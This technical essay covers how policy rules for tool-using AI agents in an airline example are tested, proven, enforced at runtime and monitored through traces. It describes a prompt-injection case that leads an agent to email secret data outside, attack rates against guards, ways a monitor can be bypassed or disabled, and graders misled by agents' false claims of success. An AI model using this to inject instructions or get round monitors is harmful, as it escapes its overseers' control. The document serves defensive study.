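Newer models do better on the older τ-bench tests, so Sierra, the company that created the benchmark, has added a harder banking domain with 698 internal documents. At its launch, the best model succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. It reached only 40% when given exactly the documents it needed, so finding the right policy was only part of the difficulty. In a later ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, Qwen3.8 Max is first with 51.3%, closely followed by Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3.

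### Faults in the tests

A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. Princeton University's leaderboard page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, including incorrect answers and contradictory policies. The highest accuracy on that page is 58.8%. *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves out the faulty tasks, lists an agent with 83.1%. The two pages may not cover the same agents, but the faulty tasks probably made good agents look much worse than they were.

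Other faults raise scores. Cao and colleagues found that the simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action. The agent then could not carry out the action, and some runs passed by accident. According to Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline*, the university removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's worked examples included tasks from the test.

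Reported accuracy also depends on which runs are counted. *MAD-OPD* (2026) follows a default that excludes crashed runs, even when the agent's own malformed tool call caused the crash. If 10 of 100 runs crash and 72 of the other 90 succeed, the reported accuracy is 80%, although only 72% of the simulated customers got what they wanted.

Sierra has since corrected many of the tasks, with the help of an audit by Amazon and proposals from Anthropic and others. *MAD-OPD* reports more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents handle emotional customers, reports automatic checks and a manual review of all 580 of its tasks, 101 of which had to be corrected before release.

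### Models as graders

A database comparison can't show whether an agent misled a customer, so testers often have another language model judge the conversation. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade all three of their agents, one of which was GPT-5 itself. They then read all 131 airline runs that the grader had marked as corrupt successes, and agreed with it on 94% to 95% of each model's runs. But they read only the flagged runs, so a grader that caught only the obvious violations could have scored just as well.

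Advani tested five models as graders on a different question, whether the agent had really completed the task. Advani measured AUROC, the chance that a grader finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best grader reached only 0.64. The graders tended to believe confident closing messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed the closing message, but did not improve further when given the full task specification. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be harder to mislead.

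A simple statistical classifier trained on labelled runs did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Advani reports that reviewers who read the 10% of runs ranked most suspicious would find 72% of false successes using the classifier's ranking, but only 13% using that of the best model-based grader. This second comparison looks unfair, because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs and about 45% of the grader's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect grader can find only 22% of them in a tenth of the runs.

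The airline could measure its grader's errors by mixing runs that contain known violations with correct runs. It should measure them separately for each rule, since a grader that detects rude messages may still miss an invented baggage policy.

### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose the airline checks the full traces of 300 test runs and finds no violations of Rule 1. If the true violation rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

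(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

The agents could therefore break the rule in almost 1% of runs. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 runs can't show that. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate is three divided by the number of clean runs, so a limit of one in a million requires about three million of them. *PolicyKG* finds no rules of a certain kind among 443 and uses the same calculation to report an upper limit of 0.67%.

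Even the 1% limit depends on several assumptions. If the 300 runs are 50 tasks repeated six times, they cover only 50 situations. An agent that always breaks the rule in some situations and never in others could still break it in nearly 6% of situations. If the grader misses a fifth of violations, the limit for the 300 runs rises from 1% to 1.2%. The calculation also assumes that test cases resemble real ones, but people who want to cheat the airline don't send typical requests. If one wording in 100,000 makes the agent skip the check, an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

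### When old results stop applying

The 300 runs cover one combination of model, instructions and tools. A model's choice of action depends on everything in its context, so a new sentence about baggage fees could also affect how it handles cancellations. Princeton's leaderboard scores 13 agents on how well they handle changes to their prompts, and the scores range from 0.77 to 1.00. Some agents are therefore much more sensitive to these changes than others, and the airline can't know how sensitive its own agent is without testing it.

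Changing the model has the widest effects, because every choice the agent makes comes from a different distribution. Changing a tool can matter just as much, even if its name and schema stay the same. If check_no_flown starts returning out-of-date results, the agent can behave exactly as it did in the tests and still cancel a used ticket. The test setup can change too. Advani's classifier scored only 0.73 when it was trained on runs by 2024 models and then graded runs by newer models. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 to play the customer, Cao and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and *MAD-OPD* used Claude Opus 4.6, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

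Rerunning the tests after every change helps, but it reveals only large differences in the rate of rare violations. If a new prompt triples the violation rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, another 300 runs will contain no violations about 41% of the time. The airline depends less on such tests for rules that ordinary code enforces. If the refund tool compares each amount with the reservation record, that check needs retesting only when the tool or the record changes, not when the model does.

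## Proving rules before a run and enforcing them during it

After 300 clean test runs, the airline's agents might still break a rule in almost 1% of cases, and an attacker may look for those cases. For rules about tool calls, two kinds of software check can give stronger assurance, and neither depends on how the model behaves. Static checking examines a program or written plan before any tool runs, and covers every path through it. Runtime enforcement examines each tool call just before it runs, and blocks any that would break a rule.

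### What can be checked in advance

Every route to *cancel* in the airline's graph passes through *check*. A program can confirm this by deleting *check* and searching for any remaining route to *cancel*. The result covers every run, including those no tester thought of.

Now suppose the airline replaces the graph with a single agent that has fourteen tools. Any tool can follow any other, so ten calls can come in 14¹⁰ different sequences, about 289 billion. The bigger difficulty is that a search gives a correct but useless result. It immediately finds a sequence that breaks Rule 1, because the first call could be a cancellation, but everybody already knew that the agent could break the rule and the question was whether it would. A graph has the same problem wherever a node contains a whole agent, because the search covers the routes between nodes but not the agent's choices inside them.

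*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs such searches automatically. It extracts the graph from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's Agent Development Kit, labels each node by type, such as model call, tool or person, and looks for faults such as dead ends and loops with no way out. For each fault, it gives a path that leads to it. In one example, a developer adds a node that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the node that sends replies. Tests that use only urgent emails would not reveal the missing connection.

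Agentproof can also check some rules about order. It turns each rule into a small automaton, a machine that moves between states as events occur. For the rule that a person must review each drafted email before the next draft, the states are "nothing owed", "review owed" and "violated". The program then searches every pairing of a graph node with an automaton state. There are at most *V* × *Q* pairings for *V* nodes and *Q* states, so the search is fast. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes.

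Xavier and colleagues wrote the 18 workflows in their evaluation and put known kinds of fault in them, so the results can't show how common such faults are in practice. Static checking did, however, find a missing review that ten random runs of the same workflow had not caught.

Agentproof would raise false alarms on the airline's graph. To check for human approval, the program removes the nodes that represent people and searches for a route to a sensitive tool. In LangGraph it identifies these nodes by the word "human" in their names, so it would treat the airline's *approve* node as a model call. Renaming the node would help, but the program would still report the route that pays refunds of up to $500 without approval, which Rule 3 permits. This is because Agentproof treats every conditional edge as possible, whatever the refund amount. Xavier and colleagues haven't measured how many false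 alarms this causes.

Ignoring values can also hide a fault. If the edge from *check* led to *cancel* regardless of the result, the search for Rule 1 would still succeed, because the check would still come first. Ruling out such a fault requires a verifier that can reason about what the tools return.

### A plan that fails verification

SOTERIA, the system by He and colleagues, does this for plans that a model writes before any tool runs. A plan consists of states, which are stages of the procedure, and transitions between them, which usually make a tool call. A transition can have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that must be true before the plan can take it. Here is a simplified version of their plan for cancelling booking RES123:

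```
LOOKUP        record = get_reservation(RES123)      -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE     hours = time since record was created -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES   if hours <= 24                        -> DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                             -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL     cancel_reservation(RES123, reason)    -> DONE
```

The plan never checks whether the customer has flown. SOTERIA turns the plan and the rules into logical conditions and passes them to Dafny, a program that tries to prove such conditions for all possible values. The conditions refer to Σ(*s*), a formula for everything known when the plan reaches state *s*. After LOOKUP, for instance, it includes whatever the contract of get_reservation guarantees about the record. In DO_CANCEL, it also includes *hours* ≤ 24.

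Some conditions concern tool contracts. If the plan calls tool *a* with arguments *v* under guard *g*, Dafny has to prove

Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ⇒ *P*ₐ(*v*)

where *P*ₐ is the tool's precondition. In words, everything known at that point must guarantee that the inputs are acceptable.

Other conditions concern progress. Every state must be reachable, and at least one of its guards must always hold:

Σ(*s*) ⇒ (*g*₁ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ)

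The plan above meets this condition because every booking is either at most 24 hours old or more than 24 hours old. If the second guard were "more than 48 hours", a 30-hour-old booking would match neither guard, so the plan would get stuck and the proof would fail.

For policy rules, SOTERIA keeps a numbered log of the calls to each tool and a record of which tools' results contributed to each variable. Both exist only in the proof. Rule 1 then requires that, at the end of the plan, for every entry in the cancellation log there is an entry in the flown-check log with a lower number, the same booking and the result "true".

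On the path to DONE, the cancellation log has one entry and the flown-check log has none, so the statement is false. SOTERIA rejects the plan before any customer loses a flight, so the mistake wastes only some computing time. SOTERIA then returns the failed rule to the model, which can add the missing check.

The model gets up to eight retries. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed when the model could use ready-made, separately verified sub-plans for procedures such as cancelling. When it had to write everything as one plan, 38 of 60 passed. If no version passes, SOTERIA runs the one for which it could prove the most and relies on a runtime monitor for the rest.

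A plan can leave some decisions to a model, such as choosing flights that suit the customer. Dafny assumes the model's choice meets a stated condition, such as having enough seats, and software checks that condition during the run. The plan can't contain loops, because the proof has to follow a finite number of steps.

The proof also covers only what the formula expresses. The formula for Rule 2 requires the refund amount to depend on a lookup of the same booking, but a refund of twice the price would meet that requirement too. In addition, the bookkeeping records which tool produced a value but not which call. Suppose a plan looks up RES123, which cost $420, and RES456, which cost $780, and then refunds $780 for RES123. It seems this plan would pass, because the amount came from a lookup and the plan did look up RES123. A tool contract that limits each refund to the price of its own booking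 would catch both mistakes.

Even a complete proof applies only to the plan, and the model that carries it out may do something else. He and colleagues added SOTERIA's components one at a time and measured the share of airline tasks with no violations:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 74% | 54% |
| With verification | 80% | 56% |
| With verification and sub-plans | 80% | 58% |
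| With a runtime monitor as well | 100% | 100% |

Verifying the plans by itself prevented few violations. Most of the improvement came from the monitor, which checks the calls the model actually makes.

### Checking each call before it runs

SOTERIA's monitor adds each proposed call to the record of the run and tests whether the extended record breaks a rule. If an agent tries to cancel reservation RES123 without first checking whether the flight has been flown, the monitor blocks the call and returns a message that the check must come first. The agent then makes the check and tries again, and the cancellation goes through.

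FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, keeps a graph of events instead of a list. Its nodes are messages, tool calls and results, and an arrow connects each event to any later event it may have influenced. This allows rules about influence, even when it passes through several agents.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary. The document contains an injected instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, reads a secret file, and proposes an email to that address. Each of these actions could be legitimate on its own, so a rule has to forbid the combination. FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones:

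```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on another tainted event. Because the second line refers to itself, taint can pass along a chain of any length. The next two lines do the same for secret data. The last line denies any action that sends something outside the company and is both tainted and influenced by secret data.

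When the agent proposes the email, FORGE suspends the call. It waits until the graph contains everything that may have influenced the call, adds facts about the recipient and the agent's identity, and derives every conclusion that follows from the rules. The email depends on the vendor's document, so it is tainted, and on the secret file, so it carries secret data. FORGE therefore derives a denial, blocks the email, and gives the agent the reason. In a test with 32 agents running at once, the median check took less than a millisecond.

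FORGE doesn't need to recognise the injected instruction or explain why the agent followed it, but it records only possible influence. It can't tell which parts of a model's context the model used, so it draws an arrow from everything in the context to whatever the model generates next. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* calls the extra arrows conservative because they may lead to more blocking. This holds for rules that forbid an influence, but the extra arrows make rules that *require* one easier to satisfy.

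Rule 2 is an example. The refund agent's context may contain both the reservation record and the customer's message "I paid $420". In FORGE's graph, the refund depends on both. A rule that requires the refund to depend on the record would allow the refund even if the agent had copied the number from the message. In a SOTERIA plan, code copies the amount from one variable to another, so its origin is much clearer. When a model writes the amount itself, it is probably better to compare the amount with the record than to trace where it came from.

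A monitor can't enforce a rule about the future, such as that every cancellation must lead to a refund, by blocking a single call. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) criticize FORGE because its policies can require an earlier action but not a later one. If the refund never happens, their own system reports a failure when the session ends, but it doesn't issue the refund. SOTERIA can check before the run that every successful path through the plan includes the refund.

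### What other guards take into account

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes an earlier and simpler system, in which users write rules with a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money (the trigger) and the recipient isn't a family member (the check), the software asks the user to confirm (the response). The software can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or have the model reconsider. According to the paper, a check before an action receives the current state and the proposed action. The check can therefore apply Rule 1 only if the state still contains the result of the flown check.

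Progent controls an agent's privileges one call at a time. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* classifies it as unable to analyze what influenced a call, while Xiao and colleagues group it with systems that track data and privileges throughout a run. If the first classification is right, Progent could block the refund agent from using the cancellation tool, but it couldn't detect whether an injected message had influenced a permitted refund.

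CaMeL makes a plan first and then executes it, which separates the choice of actions from the data they handle. A sentence injected into a document can't add a step to the plan. It might still change a value that a step uses, such as an address, so the system also has to track where data goes.

| Guard | Basis for the decision | Same verdict for the same input? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | current state and proposed call | yes, if ordinary code does the check |
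| Progent | proposed call and the agent's privileges | yes |
| CaMeL | the plan and the flow of data through it | yes, once the plan exists |
| SOTERIA's monitor | all earlier tool calls and results | yes |
| FORGE | all events that may have influenced the call | yes, unless a rule uses a model |
| Model-based guard | whatever text the developer gives the model | not necessarily |

A deterministic check can still give the wrong verdict. When He and colleagues tested AgentSpec on the airline tasks, 62% to 86% of runs had no violations, depending on the model. The range was almost the same, 60% to 82%, with NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit that they set up to have a model judge each call. They had translated their rules into AgentSpec's format, and some rules may have lost their conditions on earlier calls in the translation.

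The advantage of a deterministic guard is that its mistakes are repeatable. A developer who finds a wrong verdict can reproduce it, correct the rule and be sure the same call will get the right verdict next time. A model used as a guard might return a different verdict for the same call on another run, and its input may contain an injection aimed at the guard.

But ordinary code can't interpret language. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that allows business-class flights only for urgent trips when economy is full. Applying this rule requires judging whether an employee's explanation counts as urgent. MENTOR uses a model to turn such text into facts, and a fixed program then applies the rules to them. Even a deterministic program can reach the wrong verdict if the model labels a holiday as urgent.

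### Results for SOTERIA and FORGE

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks with four models. They used 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a test of longer jobs such as managing files and editing documents. The alternatives were an agent without a guard and three guard systems, including AgentSpec and NeMo Guardrails. SOTERIA had no violations with any model on any test, whereas the alternatives reached at most 93% conformance, the share of tasks without a violation. SOTERIA also completed more tasks within the rules than the best alternative in every case, by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. The figures for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, were:

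| Test | SOTERIA, within the rules | Best alternative, within the rules | No guard, completed at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 88.0% | 56.0% | 64.0% |
| Retail | 90.4% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Toolathlon | 18.6% | 11.6% | 30.2% |

The researchers appear to have scored runs with the same 98 formulas that the monitor enforces, so the 100% conformance mainly confirms that the monitor works as designed. They also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

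The gains in completed tasks are more informative, but most were measured on a single attempt at each task. When He and colleagues ran the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, SOTERIA completed 50.8% of tasks within the rules and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. In the airline test, SOTERIA also made a new plan whenever the customer wrote, which raised the cost per task with Opus from 32 cents without a guard to 80 cents. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, SOTERIA cost less than running without a guard (43 cents against 97).

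For prompt injection, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports results on AgentDojo, a test with tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. In the attack cases, tool results contain instructions meant to divert the agent. The researchers ran 97 tasks without attacks and 949 attack cases, five times each, with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In every row below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

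| Additional defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.9 s |
| A model limits the tools available | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | not given |
| FORGE, strict information-flow rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.2 s |
| FORGE, provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.7 s |

The strict rules forbid any consequential call once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. An agent that has read one email from outside can no longer make a payment, even if the user asked for it. The provenance rules instead depend on the individual action, including whether the user requested it and where its target came from. They let the agent complete almost twice as many tasks, with nearly the same protection.

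AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even if FORGE blocked the harmful call. Excluding those, 0.2% of attacks succeeded against the provenance rules, all by affecting the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check. The provenance rules increased the median run time by about 6% and the mean by 30%, probably because most runs were almost unaffected while a few became much longer as the agent tried to recover from blocked calls.

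### What the guarantee depends on

FORGE's developers claim that if the policy denies an action, the action never happens. This follows from the design, but only if four premises hold:

1. Every consequential action passes through the monitor.
2. The facts that the monitor uses are true.
3. The policy expresses what its authors meant.
4. Nobody has altered or disabled the monitor.

The main objection to the first premise is that an agent can affect the world without tool calls. FORGE covers the tool calls of several frameworks and two common Python libraries for web requests, but not lower-level network connections. It would also usually miss tools that the model provider runs on its own servers. The best reply is that the airline can block unmonitored routes without finding them all. If the payment service accepts only requests with a credential that the monitor adds, a request by any other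 route fails. FORGE can already add credentials to approved web requests.

This reply doesn't work for the messages an agent sends. An agent that tells a customer her $780 refund has been approved may have committed the airline to paying it, without calling any tool. The monitor could treat each message as an action and check it, but recognising a promise usually requires a model, whose verdict isn't certain.

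A monitor can also apply a correct rule to false information, such as when a check of whether a flight has been flown reads last night's database. SOTERIA stops a run when a tool's result breaks its contract, but an outdated "true" satisfies the contract. FORGE can miss an influence if one function starts several tasks at once and their messages reach the graph late.

The airline can reduce this risk by relying on fewer facts and getting each one from its original source at the last moment. For example, the cancellation tool could check the live flight records in the same database operation as the cancellation, so that the records can't change between the check and the cancellation. The records could still be wrong, but an employee who relied on them would make the same mistake.

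One of Agentproof's own examples shows how easily a policy can fail to express its purpose. The "deploy approval" policy is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, which under the paper's definitions means that approval must come after deployment. A team that deployed its software first and got approval later would pass, although the policy was presumably meant to require approval before deployment.

Defenders of formal rules can reply that the error is in a single line that anyone can inspect, and correcting it fixes every later run. An instruction in a prompt is harder to correct because the model may interpret it differently each time. This is a good reason to prefer formal rules, but it doesn't restore the guarantee, because the monitor enforces the wrong rule on every run until somebody notices the error.

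The fourth premise is doubtful if agents can change files or stop programs on the machine where the monitor runs. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* excludes policies that allow such actions, so developers must work out which actions those are. Agentproof similarly assumes that an attacker may change the workflow, but not the checker or the system that runs it.

Security engineers usually run the monitor as a separate service, under an account that the agents can't modify, and have people review every change to the policy. Protecting such a service is a hard but familiar problem that doesn't require predicting what a model will do. The airline also has to decide whether calls go through or wait if the monitor crashes. If they go through, the guarantee is lost, and if they wait, nobody gets a refund until the monitor is running again.

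### When a safe agent can't finish

A monitor that blocks every call achieves perfect conformance, but it also prevents the agent from completing tasks such as issuing refunds. Some real results come close to this. On Toolathlon with GPT-5.4-mini, 93% of AgentSpec's runs had no violations, but the agent completed no tasks within the rules.

Agents usually complete fewer tasks under stricter rules. Wang and colleagues also tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot. It prevented every dangerous task in ten categories, but the robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In the AgentDojo test, FORGE's provenance rules lowered the attack success rate by 13 percentage points and the task completion rate by 21 points.

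Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much harm a successful attack does compared with an unfinished request. If one request in 1,000 contained an attack, then at the AgentDojo rates the provenance rules would stop about 130 attacks in a million requests but leave about 212,000 more requests unfinished, or roughly 1,600 for every attack stopped. An airline would probably have fewer unfinished requests, because many of its requests are simpler than the AgentDojo tasks. An unfinished request also does little harm if an employee can take it over, while one successful attack might empty an account.

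Blocking doesn't always reduce success. FORGE's developers also tested it on τ²-bench with three newer models, and the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. The airline gains came mostly from tasks where FORGE had blocked an action. This makes sense because a blocked agent is told why and can correct its mistake, whereas a wrong cancellation would have made the task fail. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE.

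Anand and colleagues found that agents may keep attempting blocked calls and never finish, even when they are told why the calls were blocked. MENTOR therefore also recommends a next step. It represents the rules as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses the results. In each position, it marks the calls that would make a violation unavoidable and the calls that bring the agent closer to completing the task. If the agent tries to book a flight too early, MENTOR blocks the booking and recommends the distance check that has to come first. It also stops the agent from ending the run while a required booking is missing.

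Unguarded agents also leave tasks unfinished. On the retail tasks that required a change to an order, Opus 4.6 made the expected change only 57% of the time. When it failed, it had often gathered all the information and then transferred the customer to an employee. With SOTERIA, He and colleagues report, it always made the change, because the plan specified which call to make. Much of SOTERIA's higher success rate may therefore come from a good plan rather than from preventing violations.

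A plan can also be too rigid. If a customer who is cancelling booking RES123 also asks about booking RES456, SOTERIA's strict mode blocks the lookup because it isn't in the plan, even though it is harmless and breaks no rule. In ordinary mode, the agent can look up RES456 and then return to the cancellation.

Blocking an agent does the most harm halfway through a task. The airline's graph avoids this by putting approval before the cancellation, but none of the three rules requires that order. An agent without the graph could cancel the $780 booking first. If the employee then refused the refund, the monitor would correctly block it, leaving the customer with neither the booking nor the money. A check that accounted for later steps, including a possible refusal, would require approval while the agent could still stop without harming the customer.

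## Monitoring deployed agents through their traces

A program that blocks forbidden calls can't stop a mistake that no rule describes. To find such mistakes, the airline has to examine what its deployed agents did. There are thousands of runs a week, so software has to do most of the reading.

Logging, observability, monitoring and enforcement are easy to confuse. In the example of the $420 refund that becomes $4.20 because the payment tool expects cents, logging means recording events as they happen, such as the call and its receipt. Observability is the ability to work out from those records what happened, in this case that the agent and the tool used different units. A company can log everything and still lack observability, for example if nothing links the payment service's receipt to the conversation that led to it. Monitoring means searching the records for problems, perhaps by comparing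 each day's refunds with the booking prices. Enforcement means blocking an action, such as the incorrect payment. SOTERIA's runtime monitor blocks actions, so it does enforcement despite its name.

### A run as a tree of timed spans

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the data that programs report about their own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a name, a start time, an end time, attributes and the identifier of its parent span. All the spans in a run share a trace identifier, so software can assemble them into a tree.

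OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets standard names for what agents do. A call to a model is usually a `chat` span, a tool call is an `execute_tool` span, and a call to an agent is an `invoke_agent` span. The airline's run for RES123 might produce this tree (the times are invented, and the model's name would normally follow `chat`):

```
invoke_agent triage                           11.6 s
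├── chat                                       1.4 s
└── invoke_agent cancellation                 10.2 s
    ├── chat                                   1.3 s
    ├── execute_tool get_reservation           0.1 s
    ├── chat                                   1.2 s
    ├── execute_tool check_no_flown            0.2 s
    ├── chat                                   1.1 s
    ├── execute_tool cancel_reservation        0.4 s
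    ├── chat                                   1.2 s
    └── invoke_agent refund                    4.7 s
        ├── chat                               1.2 s
        ├── execute_tool get_reservation       0.1 s
        ├── chat                               1.3 s
        ├── execute_tool refund_reservation    0.9 s
        └── chat                               1.2 s
```

Honeycomb, which sells software for reading traces, advises that the calling agent should create the `invoke_agent` span, so that each handoff appears in the trace. The span that paid the refund would contain roughly the following:

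```
name        execute_tool refund_reservation
kind        INTERNAL
trace       5f2a...
span        c81e...
parent      90b7...   (invoke_agent refund)
start       14:03:07.2
end         14:03:08.1
attributes
  gen_ai.operation.name        execute_tool
  gen_ai.tool.name             refund_reservation
  gen_ai.tool.call.arguments   {"booking_id": "RES123", "amount": 420}
  gen_ai.tool.call.result      {"status": "refund confirmed"}
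```

The last two attributes are often missing. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the full content of prompts, tool calls and results appears only if the developer opts in. Without that content, the span shows that the refund tool ran for 0.9 seconds, but not which booking it refunded or how much. A reviewer could see that a flown check came before a cancellation, but couldn't tell whether both concerned the same booking, as Rule 1 requires.

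If the payment tool runs on another company's MCP server, that company's software creates its own span. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains that the server's span appears under the airline's if both sides pass on the trace's identifiers. Otherwise the spans end up in two separate traces, which somebody has to match by hand.

The conventions are still changing. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the conventions moved to their own repository in June so that the group responsible for them can work at its own pace. Their status is "Development", and TrueFoundry (2026) found that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. Version 1.37 had already renamed the attribute for the model's provider. Greptime considers the core concepts settled and calls building on them "a reasonable bet", but a company that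 builds on them should record which version its software uses.

### What an ordinary trace leaves out

The standard attributes for an agent's span include its name, its version, the conversation and the number of tokens. These can help show why an agent was slow or expensive, but such a trace usually lacks the facts that the airline's rules depend on.

An agent's trace may not record human approval. If an employee approves the $780 refund for RES456 on a separate screen, the trace may show only a long pause before the payment.

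A trace also doesn't show where the refund amount came from, so it can't settle whether the agent followed Rule 2.

The trace also doesn't show what authority the agent had to make a call. The span names the tool and belongs to the refund agent, but it doesn't show which credential the agent used or who authorized the payment.

Finally, the result attribute contains what the tool returned, which may differ from what changed in the outside system. OpenTelemetry software also normally sends a span only when the operation ends, so the power failure in the double refund might have left the first payment without a span.

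A wrong call can also look the same as a right one in a trace. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor that reads only the records an agent already produces, and takes a median of seven microseconds per trace. To test it, corrupted calls that still matched the tools' schemas were inserted into 374 runs. These calls ran normally, so the monitor's first check fired no more often on those runs (3.2%) than on the same tasks without corruption (3.5%).

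### Five general rules on recorded runs

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how many harmful runs a few general rules can find from traces alone. They replayed recorded runs from existing benchmarks, rather than running agents themselves, through monitoring software including MonPoly, a program that checks sequences of events against rules in metric first-order temporal logic. Rules in this logic can refer to earlier events (temporal), particular things such as a booking (first-order), and elapsed time (metric).

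All five rules require an approval before a risky action. They cover destroying something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data outside, and operating or reconfiguring a device or system. The first rule is:

□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ♦ approved(*a*))

Here □ means "at every point in the run" and ♦ means "at some point up to now".

The software classified each tool by looking for certain words in its name. It would count the airline's cancel_reservation as destructive, but it would miss refunds because refund_reservation contains none of the listed words. It would count a tool called transfer_to_human as a payment because the name contains "transfer". The software's classifications exactly matched labels assigned by hand for 47 of 54 tool names.

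| Recorded runs | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, no attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC, all attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| R-Judge, unsafe | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| R-Judge, safe | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

STAC contains chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but lead to a harmful last step. It has no harmless runs, so the 71.8% detection rate on it has no matching false-alarm rate. In R-Judge, most of the harm is in the text, such as unsafe advice, which rules about tool calls can't detect.

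The AgentDojo rates come from runs by a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Only 123 of those runs were benign, so the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%. Across 22 models, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of benign runs. The paper says its keywords were never adjusted, but also that validation led to two corrections, which raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%. Both corrections seem reasonable, but results on new data would be more convincing.

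AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so the rules didn't really test for approval. Every risky action broke a rule, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword list would have produced the same verdicts. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where legitimate users often pay people, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs.

In AgentDojo, the user sends a single message at the start and cannot approve anything later. In τ-bench, a simulated customer replies throughout, and in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs the customer explicitly gave permission before the agent made a change. The same rules might therefore raise fewer false alarms on τ-bench's airline conversations, though nobody has measured this.

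### A twelve-field trace format

Kekatos and colleagues propose that each event in a trace should record twelve fields. For the $780 refund, they might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| timestamp | 09:14:07, 7 October 2026 |
| actor | refund agent |
| tool | refund_reservation |
| action | commit money |
| object | booking RES456 |
| recipient | the card used for the booking |
| source | price in the reservation record |
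| approval_id | the employee's approval, number 31 |
| session_id | the customer's conversation, number 8812 |
| state_before | cancelled, nothing refunded |
| state_after | cancelled, $780 refunded |
| trust_domain | the airline's reservation system |

OpenTelemetry's spans already record times, which are missing from the three attack benchmarks. Recording the approval, the source and the two states would supply most of the other missing facts. With timestamps, the airline could correct Rule 1 by requiring a flown check within the ten minutes before a cancellation, so that a check from the previous day would not count.

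The format has no separate field for the amount, which in this example appears only in the final state. The actor field identifies the agent but not the authority behind its action. If the software fills in state_after from the tool's reply, the field only repeats that reply, and the airline would have to query the payment service separately to confirm the change. The study also found that the recorded origin of data can be unreliable when outsiders can influence the material a monitor uses to determine that origin.

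### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the airline's agents complete 100,000 runs, of which 100 are harmful, and the general rules perform as they did on AgentDojo. The rules would catch about 70 of the harmful runs but also flag 29.3% of the other 99,900, or roughly 29,300 false alarms. At five minutes each, reviewing the flagged runs would take over 2,400 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person and about 35 hours for each harmful run caught.

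The share of flagged runs that are really harmful is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

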